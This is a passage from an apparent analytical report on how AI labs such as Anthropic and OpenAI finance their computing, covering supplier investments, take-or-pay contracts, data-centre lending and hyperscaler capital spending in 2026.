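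If OpenAI does well, Amazon also gains as a shareholder. OpenAI's autumn round valued it at $1.25 trillion, which would make Amazon's $50 billion stake worth roughly $70 billion. Gains on Amazon's investment in Anthropic have already raised its reported profit. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of these gains in the first quarter of 2026. In the second, it reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, and a net profit of $62.6 billion. Net profit fell to $20.7 billion in the third quarter, when Anthropic held no new funding round to raise the recorded value of Amazon's preferred shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put that quarter's adjustment at only $39 million.

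If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose the value of its OpenAI shares and the remaining payments under the contract. It would also be left with the computing capacity it had built for OpenAI. At OpenAI's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, the two gigawatts of Trainium capacity would cost about $100 billion, though Amazon may pay less because it designs its own chips. Amazon could rent the capacity to others if demand held up, but would struggle to do so if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI collapsed.

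### What the suppliers get

A signed contract makes it easier for a cloud provider to justify building capacity. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capex this year, and its free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Anthropic must pay Amazon its $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, so Amazon can build with a known minimum income. Amazon told investors that it recovers the cost of its servers in under three years on contracts of five years or more, according to a summary by VectorShift.

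The labs are also the largest customers for chips that compete with Nvidia's. Amazon, Google and AMD need big users to prove that their chips can train leading models. Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and Amazon announced OpenAI's Trainium order together with its $50 billion investment in the lab. By mid-2026 Amazon's chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, has to match the support that Nvidia gives its buyers, according to Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson.

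Specialised chips carry more risk, however. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to rent to another customer, because fewer customers can use them. A supplier of such chips therefore has more reason to keep its main customer in business.

Cloud companies also make money by reselling the labs' models to their own customers. Sales through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS now also sells OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra.

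Investing in several labs protects a cloud company if its favourite falls behind. Amazon had backed Anthropic for more than two years when reports appeared that it might invest $10 billion in OpenAI. In December 2025 experts told Roytburg (2025), in *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game*, that ChatGPT was "still seen as the Kleenex of AI", a brand name that stands for the whole type of product. Microsoft now has stakes in both companies, and Google owns about 14% of Anthropic while its own Gemini models compete with Claude.

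These investments can also be very profitable. After the listing Amazon held about 1.9 billion Anthropic shares, or 14.7% of the company, worth about $235 billion at the price on 3 December. It had spent $18 billion on those shares and on notes convertible into about 1.6 billion more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said shortly before the listing that the company had not invested to make a quick profit.

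Most of these shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. Newsquawk notes that such deals have historically stayed out of formal merger review because the investors avoid taking control. Competition authorities have still paid attention to them.

### What the labs get

Suppliers can provide more money than most investors, and they have a reason to accept less favourable terms because they also profit from their sales to the labs. The terms vary widely. The seven suppliers in Anthropic's listing paid the public price and got no votes, so Anthropic raised their money without selling more shares to the public. Broadcom's credit saves cash while a data centre is starting up, but its 9% interest rate is nearly twice that on US government bonds. Amazon's early notes became very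 expensive for Anthropic's other shareholders.

Access to chips may be worth more to the labs than cheap money. Protos' *Inside AMD and Anthropic's 'chips for shares' deal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that large cloud companies had limited how much compute Anthropic could get. By mid-2026, customers had reserved most of AWS's capacity for 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter bill for short-notice compute shows how expensive it is not to have a reservation. Anthropic's deal with AMD covers up to two gigawatts of new chips from the first half of 2027.

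This access leaves labs less free to choose their equipment and funders. Some of Google's and AMD's funding depends on Anthropic leasing or installing their equipment, and Anthropic told investors that the listing could give it more choice. PitchBook warned that a retreat by Amazon or Google would damage both Anthropic's revenue and its shareholder base, because each is a major investor and sales channel.

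### Is the demand real?

Protos describes AMD's investment as "a de facto rebate". AMD promised up to $5 billion to a customer that promised to buy more than $20 billion of compute, which resembles a discount of up to 25%. Unlike a normal discount, an investment doesn't reduce AMD's revenue. But AMD got shares for its money, so the investment works as a discount only to the extent that AMD overpaid for them. The shares it bought for $2.5 billion, at $83 each, were worth about $3.6 billion on 3 December.

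AWS had a backlog of $496 billion at the end of June. If that includes the full value of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, the two labs account for $248 billion, or half of it. Amazon owns part of both companies and has paid them $68 billion, so the backlog is weaker evidence of demand than the total suggests.

Amazon's defence is that even $220 billion of spending this year won't give it enough capacity to meet demand, according to Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Jassy said in October that customers were "gobbling it up". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the accounts partly support him. AWS's revenue is running at $184 billion a year. If both labs were already paying the average amounts in their contracts, they would provide about $28 billion of that, or 15%, but they would account for more than half of the past year's growth. The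 argument is therefore stronger for AWS's existing business than for its expansion.

Anthropic's customers are another reason to think that much of the demand is real. By the middle of 2026 nearly 12,000 organisations were each spending at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Most of them have no financial ties to its suppliers. If customers like these pay enough to cover the labs' bills, the suppliers' investments only speed up construction that would have happened anyway. This is harder to argue for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue has stalled and which lost far more than Anthropic in 2025.

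Some suppliers depend much more than others on the answer. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly contract value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | about 2,300% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could lose Anthropic as a customer and remain very profitable. Broadcom would lose a major customer while holding up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. It has also guaranteed part of the debt that banks and investors are providing for Anthropic's chips, which could cost it up to about $43 billion. Outside shareholders may find such links hard to trace. Of the 18 relationships that Cape Fear Advisors examined, only four appeared by name in both Anthropic's prospectus and the partner's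 2026 filings. Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company".

### The telecom loans of 2000

Suppliers have long lent money to their customers, and carmakers and aircraft makers still do. The best-known failure came around 2000, when makers of telephone equipment lent new network companies the money to buy their products. By September 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in financing, about a quarter of its annual sales. It had offered up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that sold wireless connections to office buildings and had annual revenue of less than $1 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent roughly $700 million. Many other new carriers failed too. Lucent lost loans and customers at the same time, and its sales fell by more than half in two years.

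Amazon's position is safer. It has paid or promised $83 billion to the two labs, about 12% of its 2025 sales, and its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the past twelve months. Most of its investment is in shares or in notes that it expects to convert into shares. Shares have no repayment date, so a shareholder can't push a struggling lab into bankruptcy by demanding its money back, though it usually loses everything if the lab does go bankrupt. The labs also have far more revenue than Winstar had. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in a single quarter.

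Broadcom looks more like Lucent. It offers Anthropic credit to spend on Broadcom equipment, and the $42 billion it has promised equals about two thirds of its sales in the 2025 financial year, though those sales have grown quickly since. Anthropic may never use the full amount, and it is a much stronger borrower than Winstar was.

In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half of the money would come from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that growing ties among AI companies, and between them and lenders, meant that a fall in share prices could lead to losses on loans. In 2026, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, argued that supplier guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate the risk elsewhere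 in the financial system. If Anthropic's revenue fell during a wider slump, its new notes to Broadcom would cost 13%, and Broadcom would get more shares for each note because Anthropic's share price would be lower. If Anthropic also stopped paying for its leased chips, Broadcom would have to cover lenders' losses at a time when the chips were likely to sell for the least.

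## How much computing have the labs promised to buy, and can they get out of it?

Broadcom's leases and credit are only part of what Anthropic has signed. In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, but that figure comes from suppliers' filings, company announcements and press reports, because OpenAI has not published a prospectus.

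The two totals also differ in scope, because Anthropic's includes long leases on data centres and OpenAI's covers only contracts for cloud services and computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) applies the narrower definition to both and gets $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed contracts worth $70.9 billion, and Meta has signed $65.2 billion. Microsoft and Meta build much of their own capacity, so most of their spending is recorded as capital expenditure.

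### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic had about $320 billion of obligations on 30 September, including $313.8 billion of purchase commitments, according to the National Law Review. The purchase commitments had grown almost sixfold in nine months, from $55 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $451.2 billion on leases that it had signed by 30 September but that hadn't yet started. The remaining $130 billion or so is probably mostly commitments it signed after that date.

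The payments start fairly low and then rise steeply. According to a Reuters report on the 2 November version, carried by The Standard as *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $378 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or roughly $116 billion a year. Anthropic's compute cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $39 billion a year at that pace.

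The other half of the total falls between 2031 and 2045. Some of it is rent on buildings. For example, capefearadvisors found that Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts for 20 years at a Kentucky site owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf.

These are the largest contracts described in Anthropic's prospectus. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the Google amount is the later, higher one.

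| Supplier | Amount | Chips | Dates | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Google's TPUs | Five-year leases, some started in 2026, more from 2027 | No, except after a default |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Google's TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
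| SpaceX's AI unit | up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Trainium and others | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Nvidia | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
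| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Nvidia | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | Nvidia | Ends in 2034 | In part: Anthropic or Lambda can cancel $34.9 billion if Lambda has no lease on the building by the deadline |
| AMD | probably more than $20 billion, with no fixed sum | AMD's MI450 | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |

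The first seven rows add up to about $644 billion, even counting the SpaceX contract at its maximum. At least $257 billion of the $900.9 billion is therefore for other agreements, many of them probably data-centre leases. Anthropic can end some of its leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

AMD's contract is outside the $900.9 billion because it has no fixed sum. The total also excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other TPU providers for capacity due between 2028 and 2031. These two items make up nearly all of the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated separately.

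Press totals from before the November filings mix these categories. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion combined firm commitments with potential spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure by adding minimums, maximums and estimates for the named deals. That sum includes money that Anthropic leaves out of its own total, but it is still lower than Anthropic's total because it omits the unnamed leases.

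### Contracts that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses them

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus quoted by CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion of its commitment. The Amazon contract has similar terms.

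Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year until 2033, close to Anthropic's entire annual compute bill at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic must pay even if it leaves the machines idle. It could perhaps rent some of them out if its contracts allow that. AIStockWire notes that companies often resell leased capacity as cloud services.

Broadcom's leases are just as hard to leave, because neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. A single five-year lease carries $125.2 billion of rent before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and is probably most of the Broadcom total. The lease is part of a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide a data centre's site, power and daily operation and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that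 also compete with it, but it owes the rent on specialised chips even if a better chip comes out.

AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The exits in Anthropic's contracts mostly protect it against a supplier that fails to deliver. Nscale, for instance, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so a late data centre would delay Anthropic's payments. The exits don't help if Anthropic needs less computing than it expected, for example because demand for Claude falls.

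### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the big exception. Under the original agreement, which began in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Those payments would total roughly $45 billion. Later agreements raised the possible total to $84.5 billion by the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus and to $120.5 billion by October. Once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month.

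Under the newer terms, neither side can cancel during short initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90 days' notice applies. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it could leave by the end of June, having paid at most about $22 billion for the period from December. Most of the $120.5 billion is therefore optional, and a newspaper total that adds all of it to Google's minimum overstates what Anthropic is bound to pay.

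The same clause lets SpaceX take the capacity back, and SpaceX trains its own Grok models in Colossus. If SpaceX wanted the chips for itself, Anthropic would have three months to replace one of its largest sources of computing, probably at the higher short-notice prices that already hurt its third-quarter results. Anthropic's locked contracts with Google and Amazon protect it against this risk.

### OpenAI's changing targets

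OpenAI's published and leaked totals have moved in both directions within a year:

| Became public | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments to cloud companies and chipmakers |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | To 2030 | Compute target given to investors |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | To 2030 | Forecast of compute spending |
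| September 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure, in a presentation from July |

The shorter period accounts for part of February's drop. In July OpenAI raised its compute spending forecast to give its models an edge while computing power was scarce, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). In September it still considered itself very short of compute, a person familiar with its data told the New York Times (relayed by 鲍 and 张). OpenAI made the $750 billion and $856 billion forecasts before its revenue growth stalled in the autumn, so it may well revise them again.

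### What OpenAI has signed

Five contracts make up the $730 billion. The amounts below come mainly from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock-market report, which warns that many are maximums.

| Supplier | Amount | Dates and capacity | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | About five years from 2027, up to 4.5 gigawatts | Not public |
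| Microsoft | $250 billion | No published schedule | Not public |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Eight years, including two gigawatts of Trainium chips | Not public |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | Three contracts | Partial |
| Cerebras, a chip designer | more than $20 billion | To 2028 | Partial |

AIStockWire found no public statement of whether OpenAI can cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which are worth $688 billion together. Outsiders can't check whether these contracts are as strict as Anthropic's, but they may be, since suppliers building data centres for one customer have good reason to demand a minimum purchase.

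OpenAI's deals with chipmakers are harder to value because the companies announced them in gigawatts. In October 2025 OpenAI and AMD announced a plan for six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as the installations progressed. The same month OpenAI and Broadcom announced ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of the first chip, Jalapeno, in its 2027 financial year.

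The Broadcom plan depends on other companies too. The Information reported that it had an $18 billion financing problem, with Broadcom willing to pay for production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Nvidia's ten-gigawatt deal never got past a non-binding letter of intent. Chip deals like these probably account for much of the gap between the $730 billion of contracts and the older $1.4 trillion figure.

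OpenAI could probably drop part of its spending plan without breaking its promises to cloud suppliers. If it pays Oracle and Amazon in equal yearly amounts and uses up its Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts by the end of 2030, the five contracts would cost about $620 billion by then, against $856 billion in the plan. The remaining $240 billion or so would be for chips, data centres or services that these contracts don't cover, and OpenAI could probably cut at least some of that. The uncovered amount may be larger, because payments usually start small and Microsoft's may run past 2030.

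Even a contract the customer can't cancel depends on the customer being able to pay. On 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's weak revenue, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is worth almost 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. If OpenAI ran short of money, suppliers this dependent on it might accept lower or later payments rather than lose it as a customer.

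### What happened to Stargate

In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the US, with OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. OpenAI later used the name for projects in other countries too. By April 2026 the name covered the company's whole computing strategy, which is mostly to rent capacity, according to Clubic's *Stargate perd ses dirigeants et gèle le Royaume-Uni*. OpenAI owned no data centre outright at that point, and three of the executives in charge of infrastructure had left or were about to leave.

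OpenAI cut or changed three projects in the spring of 2026:

- **Abilene, Texas.** OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their main site from about 1.2 gigawatts to about two. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* listed financing problems, power delays and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts among the reasons. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the land.
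- **Norway.** OpenAI had discussed leasing about half of a 230-megawatt site in Narvik but never signed. Microsoft took the capacity, and OpenAI now plans to use computing there through Microsoft's cloud, according to Liberal.gr's *CNBC*.
- **The UK.** OpenAI paused a project announced in September 2025 that was to begin with 8,000 chips in the north-east of England. It blamed industrial electricity prices, which were four times those in the US, and unsettled copyright rules on training AI.

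OpenAI made these changes by dropping expansions and options, and no press account describes it breaking a signed purchase contract. Meanwhile, its signed contracts grew, and the one with Amazon rose from $38 billion to $138 billion in February. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can get out of contracts it has signed.

The Norwegian case also shows how a large commitment can influence later decisions. OpenAI said that buying through Microsoft was cheaper because the spending counted towards the $250 billion it already owed. A separate lease with Nscale would have cost extra. Once a lab has promised a supplier a large minimum, that supplier's capacity looks cheaper than anyone else's until the lab has spent that amount.

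Oracle said in November that the Abilene site in Texas was nearly finished and that the next site, in Shackelford County, had its permits. It also said it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026).

### Why sign years ahead?

Data centres and chips take a long time to build, so labs have to order computing before they know how much they'll need. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it would have bought most of its computing for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. Its total revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Few companies could have forecast that growth, and Anthropic had to rent another $5.0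 billion of compute at short notice.

Ordering too little compute has usually cost Anthropic more than ordering too much would have. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving its paying customers and took in $16.3 billion from them. After partner fees and marketing, each dollar of serving compute brought in about $5.50. If a shortage would make Anthropic turn customers away, reserving an extra dollar of compute pays off as long as the chance of needing it is above about 18% (1 divided by 5.5). If Anthropic could buy compute at short notice instead, that chance would have to be higher. At one and a half times the long-term price, for example, it would have to be above two thirds.

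This is a rough guide, since it covers one unit of capacity for one period. Anthropic's contracts last five to ten years, during which prices will probably fall and demand could drop, so a mistake costs much more than a single bad quarter. The calculation is also of little use for research compute, which takes up most of Anthropic's capacity and doesn't bring in revenue directly. But it explains why a lab with high margins would rather risk having too much capacity than too little.

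Scarcity is another reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said recently that the supply chain could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Anthropic told investors that AI development would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The largest cloud companies were also unwilling to provide all the capacity it wanted because they increasingly saw it as a competitor, the Wall Street Journal reported from a draft prospectus, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. So Anthropic also went to Nscale, Lambda and SpaceX. Smaller suppliers need long contracts even more than Amazon does, because they borrow against those contracts to build capacity.

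### Could the commitments deter rivals?

Another explanation for building early comes from *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Avinash Dixit, 1980), which shows how an established company can keep a newcomer out by paying for capacity in advance. The company no longer counts that cost when deciding how much to produce, so it will produce more and charge less if a rival appears.

Suppose the market price is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold. Each unit costs $20 in capacity and $20 to produce, and a newcomer must also spend $300 to enter the market.

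1. If neither company has paid for capacity in advance, each unit costs both of them $40. Competing, they sell 20 units each at a price of $60. The newcomer earns $400, which is more than its $300 entry cost, so it enters.
2. Now suppose the established company has already paid for 30 units of capacity. Using them costs only $20 a unit, so its best choice is to sell all 30 even if the newcomer enters.
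3. The newcomer's best response is to sell 15 units, which brings the price to $55. It earns $225, less than its entry cost, so it stays out.
4. The established company sells its 30 units at $70 and earns $900, instead of the $400 it would have earned with a rival in the market.

In this example the established company would sell 30 units even with no rivals, so it doesn't need to keep idle capacity as a threat. Dixit found that the threat works only if the company can't recover the money it spent on the capacity and if using that capacity would still be its best choice after the newcomer arrived.

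Take-or-pay contracts fit the second condition well. Once Anthropic owes Google $121.3 billion regardless of use, running Claude on that capacity costs almost nothing extra, so Anthropic would rather cut prices than leave the chips idle. Its SpaceX contract has little of this effect because rivals know Anthropic could cancel it. Announcements alone also have little effect. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion may have impressed competitors in 2025, but they could see from its later targets how much of that figure could change.

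The rest of the theory fits less well. In Dixit's model one company moves first, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX have all been expanding at the same time, and none has withdrawn. Early contracts probably hurt rivals more directly, by taking chips and power they would otherwise have bought. Hess's account of OpenAI seeking an edge in the competition for compute is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence of a deliberate plan to keep others out. Long delivery times and the chip shortage would explain most of these contracts even if no lab had considered deterring rivals.

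## Who pays to build the data centres, and what could hold them up?

Many of the data centres that the labs have promised to rent don't exist yet, and the labs can't afford to build them. The largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise from investors, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research group Epoch AI. Cloud companies, neoclouds and lenders therefore pay for most of the building and expect to recover the money from the labs' rent.

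### What happens if a lab stops paying?

Suppose a lab agrees to rent a data centre for five years at $3 billion a year, and a neocloud builds it for $10 billion. The money moves in this order:

1. The neocloud puts in $2 billion and sets up a separate company to own the building and the chips. That company borrows the other $8 billion at 8% interest, with the lab's contract as security.
2. The company pays the chipmakers and builders as they deliver, before the lab has paid any rent.
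3. The data centre opens and the lab starts paying. Of each year's $3 billion, $0.5 billion covers electricity and other running costs, and about $2 billion goes to the lenders. The neocloud keeps the remaining $0.5 billion.

If the lab stops paying after two years, the company still owes its lenders about $5.2 billion. A new tenant paying $2.5 billion a year would cover the running costs and repay the lenders in full, but the neocloud would lose half of its $2 billion. If the new tenant paid only $1.5 billion a year, the lenders would also lose about $2.6 billion. The chipmakers and builders would keep what they had earned, though they might lose future orders.

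If a chipmaker has guaranteed the loan, as Broadcom did in the Big Sky deal, it would have to cover the lenders' loss. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, describes a $15 billion package for Anthropic's site in Hubbard, Texas, that also combines bank loans with guarantees from chip suppliers.

In late 2026 a lender could probably replace a failed lab with another customer without a loss, unless the lab had failed because demand for AI collapsed. Rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

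CoreWeave (2026) expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and those customers could lose money if it failed. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet build mostly with their own cash and general borrowing, so their shareholders would bear any losses first. Meta shares the cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with partners. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion, which leaves about $33 billion for other investors. Meta will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029.

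### How much are the builders spending?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. This table combines Fitzgerald's record of their guidance with third-quarter figures from the Financial Times, which Finance.ua, a Ukrainian site, relayed:

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in late October | Capex, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
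|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $207 billion | about −$26 billion |

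Fitzgerald puts third-quarter spending slightly higher, at $210 billion, because he includes Amazon's finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. By his count, the four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance they must spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December, roughly as much as in the record third quarter.

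Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its "first quarter" of fiscal 2027 is July to September 2026, but its $170 billion forecast covers the calendar year. In July, Microsoft lowered that forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion. It was then spreading long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the capex it reports each year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Microsoft said its plans had not changed. It later cut the forecast to $170 billion because of late deliveries.

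SpaceX is smaller but growing faster. Its AI unit accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion of capex in the third quarter (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). The unit's revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion, mostly from renting capacity to companies such as Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Sriram reported that SpaceX expected capex to stay near its third-quarter level, but Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) gives the company's fourth-quarter guidance as $35 billion to $40 billion. The higher figure fits better with SpaceX's planned full-year spending of $88.1 billion.

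Oracle expects up to $95 billion of capital spending in its 2027 financial year, which began in June 2026. Customers should repay $20 billion to $25 billion of that, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts of capacity and pass ten gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). CoreWeave plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026, about three times the revenue it expects for the year.

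The companies have said less about 2027, but their comments suggest that spending will rise. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Alphabet expects a significant increase, and UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) put its 2027 capex above $300 billion, though Alphabet's finance chief gave no number in the remarks UDN quoted. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Forecasts collected in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* put capex for all hyperscalers at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

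SpaceX's plan for 2027 is the hardest to believe. Kiplinger's *SpaceX's Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of $278 billion in spending and an earlier S&P Global estimate of nearly $200 billion. SpaceX wants to add ten gigawatts in 2027, which would cost $300 billion to $500 billion at Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Unless leases cover part of that, even a $278 billion budget looks too small.

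Capex guidance also leaves out what the builders have promised to buy later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. The total exceeds Anthropic's $900.9 billion, but Alphabet has search advertising to help pay for it.

### Spending faster than the cash comes in

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. It calculated that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, The Decoder reported. In that quarter, capex did exceed operating cash flow for four of the five companies combined. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about −$45 billion, compared with $36.4 billion a year earlier, and Microsoft's $18.6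 billion offset less than half of that shortfall.

Some of the shortfall may be temporary. Alphabet's figure includes a European Commission fine and a stock of TPU systems that it plans to sell. Meta's deficit was small, but it was its first since going public in 2012. The four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

The builders are filling the gap with bonds, share sales and leases, according to FactSet (2026). Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares. Meta plans to raise as much as $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so chipmakers are now helping to finance one of the richest builders as well as the labs. Amazon's quarterly interest expense more than tripled in a year, from $538 million to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro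 decepciona* (2026). Amazon can easily afford this, with an operating profit of $28.1 billion for the quarter.

CoreWeave has much less financial room. It paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter, which was four times its operating profit and 23% of its revenue. It has nearly $47 billion of debt. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out new unsecured debt for the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending next year, so its growth depends even more on its customers and suppliers.

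Oracle falls between these extremes. It had $125.3 billion of debt and $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August. In October it promised to raise only $20 billion more through its 2030 financial year, half from debt and half from shares, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the first half of 2028. Its shares rose more than 8%. The plan depends heavily on OpenAI, whose contract of about $300 billion is nearly half of Oracle's $638 billion order book. Oracle expects 12% of the order book to become revenue in the first year and 34% in the next two. The rest, about $345 billion, would come after mid-2029.

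Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, wiping out about $500 billion in market value. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) called it the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon fell about 7%, and the Financial Times put the combined loss across the big technology companies at almost $900 billion. AI spending was only part of the reason. Google's search revenue grew 12%, less than the 15% analysts had expected, and Amazon's forecast for the holiday season was weak. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported positive free cash flow and capex below its own forecast.

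### Cloud sales and order books

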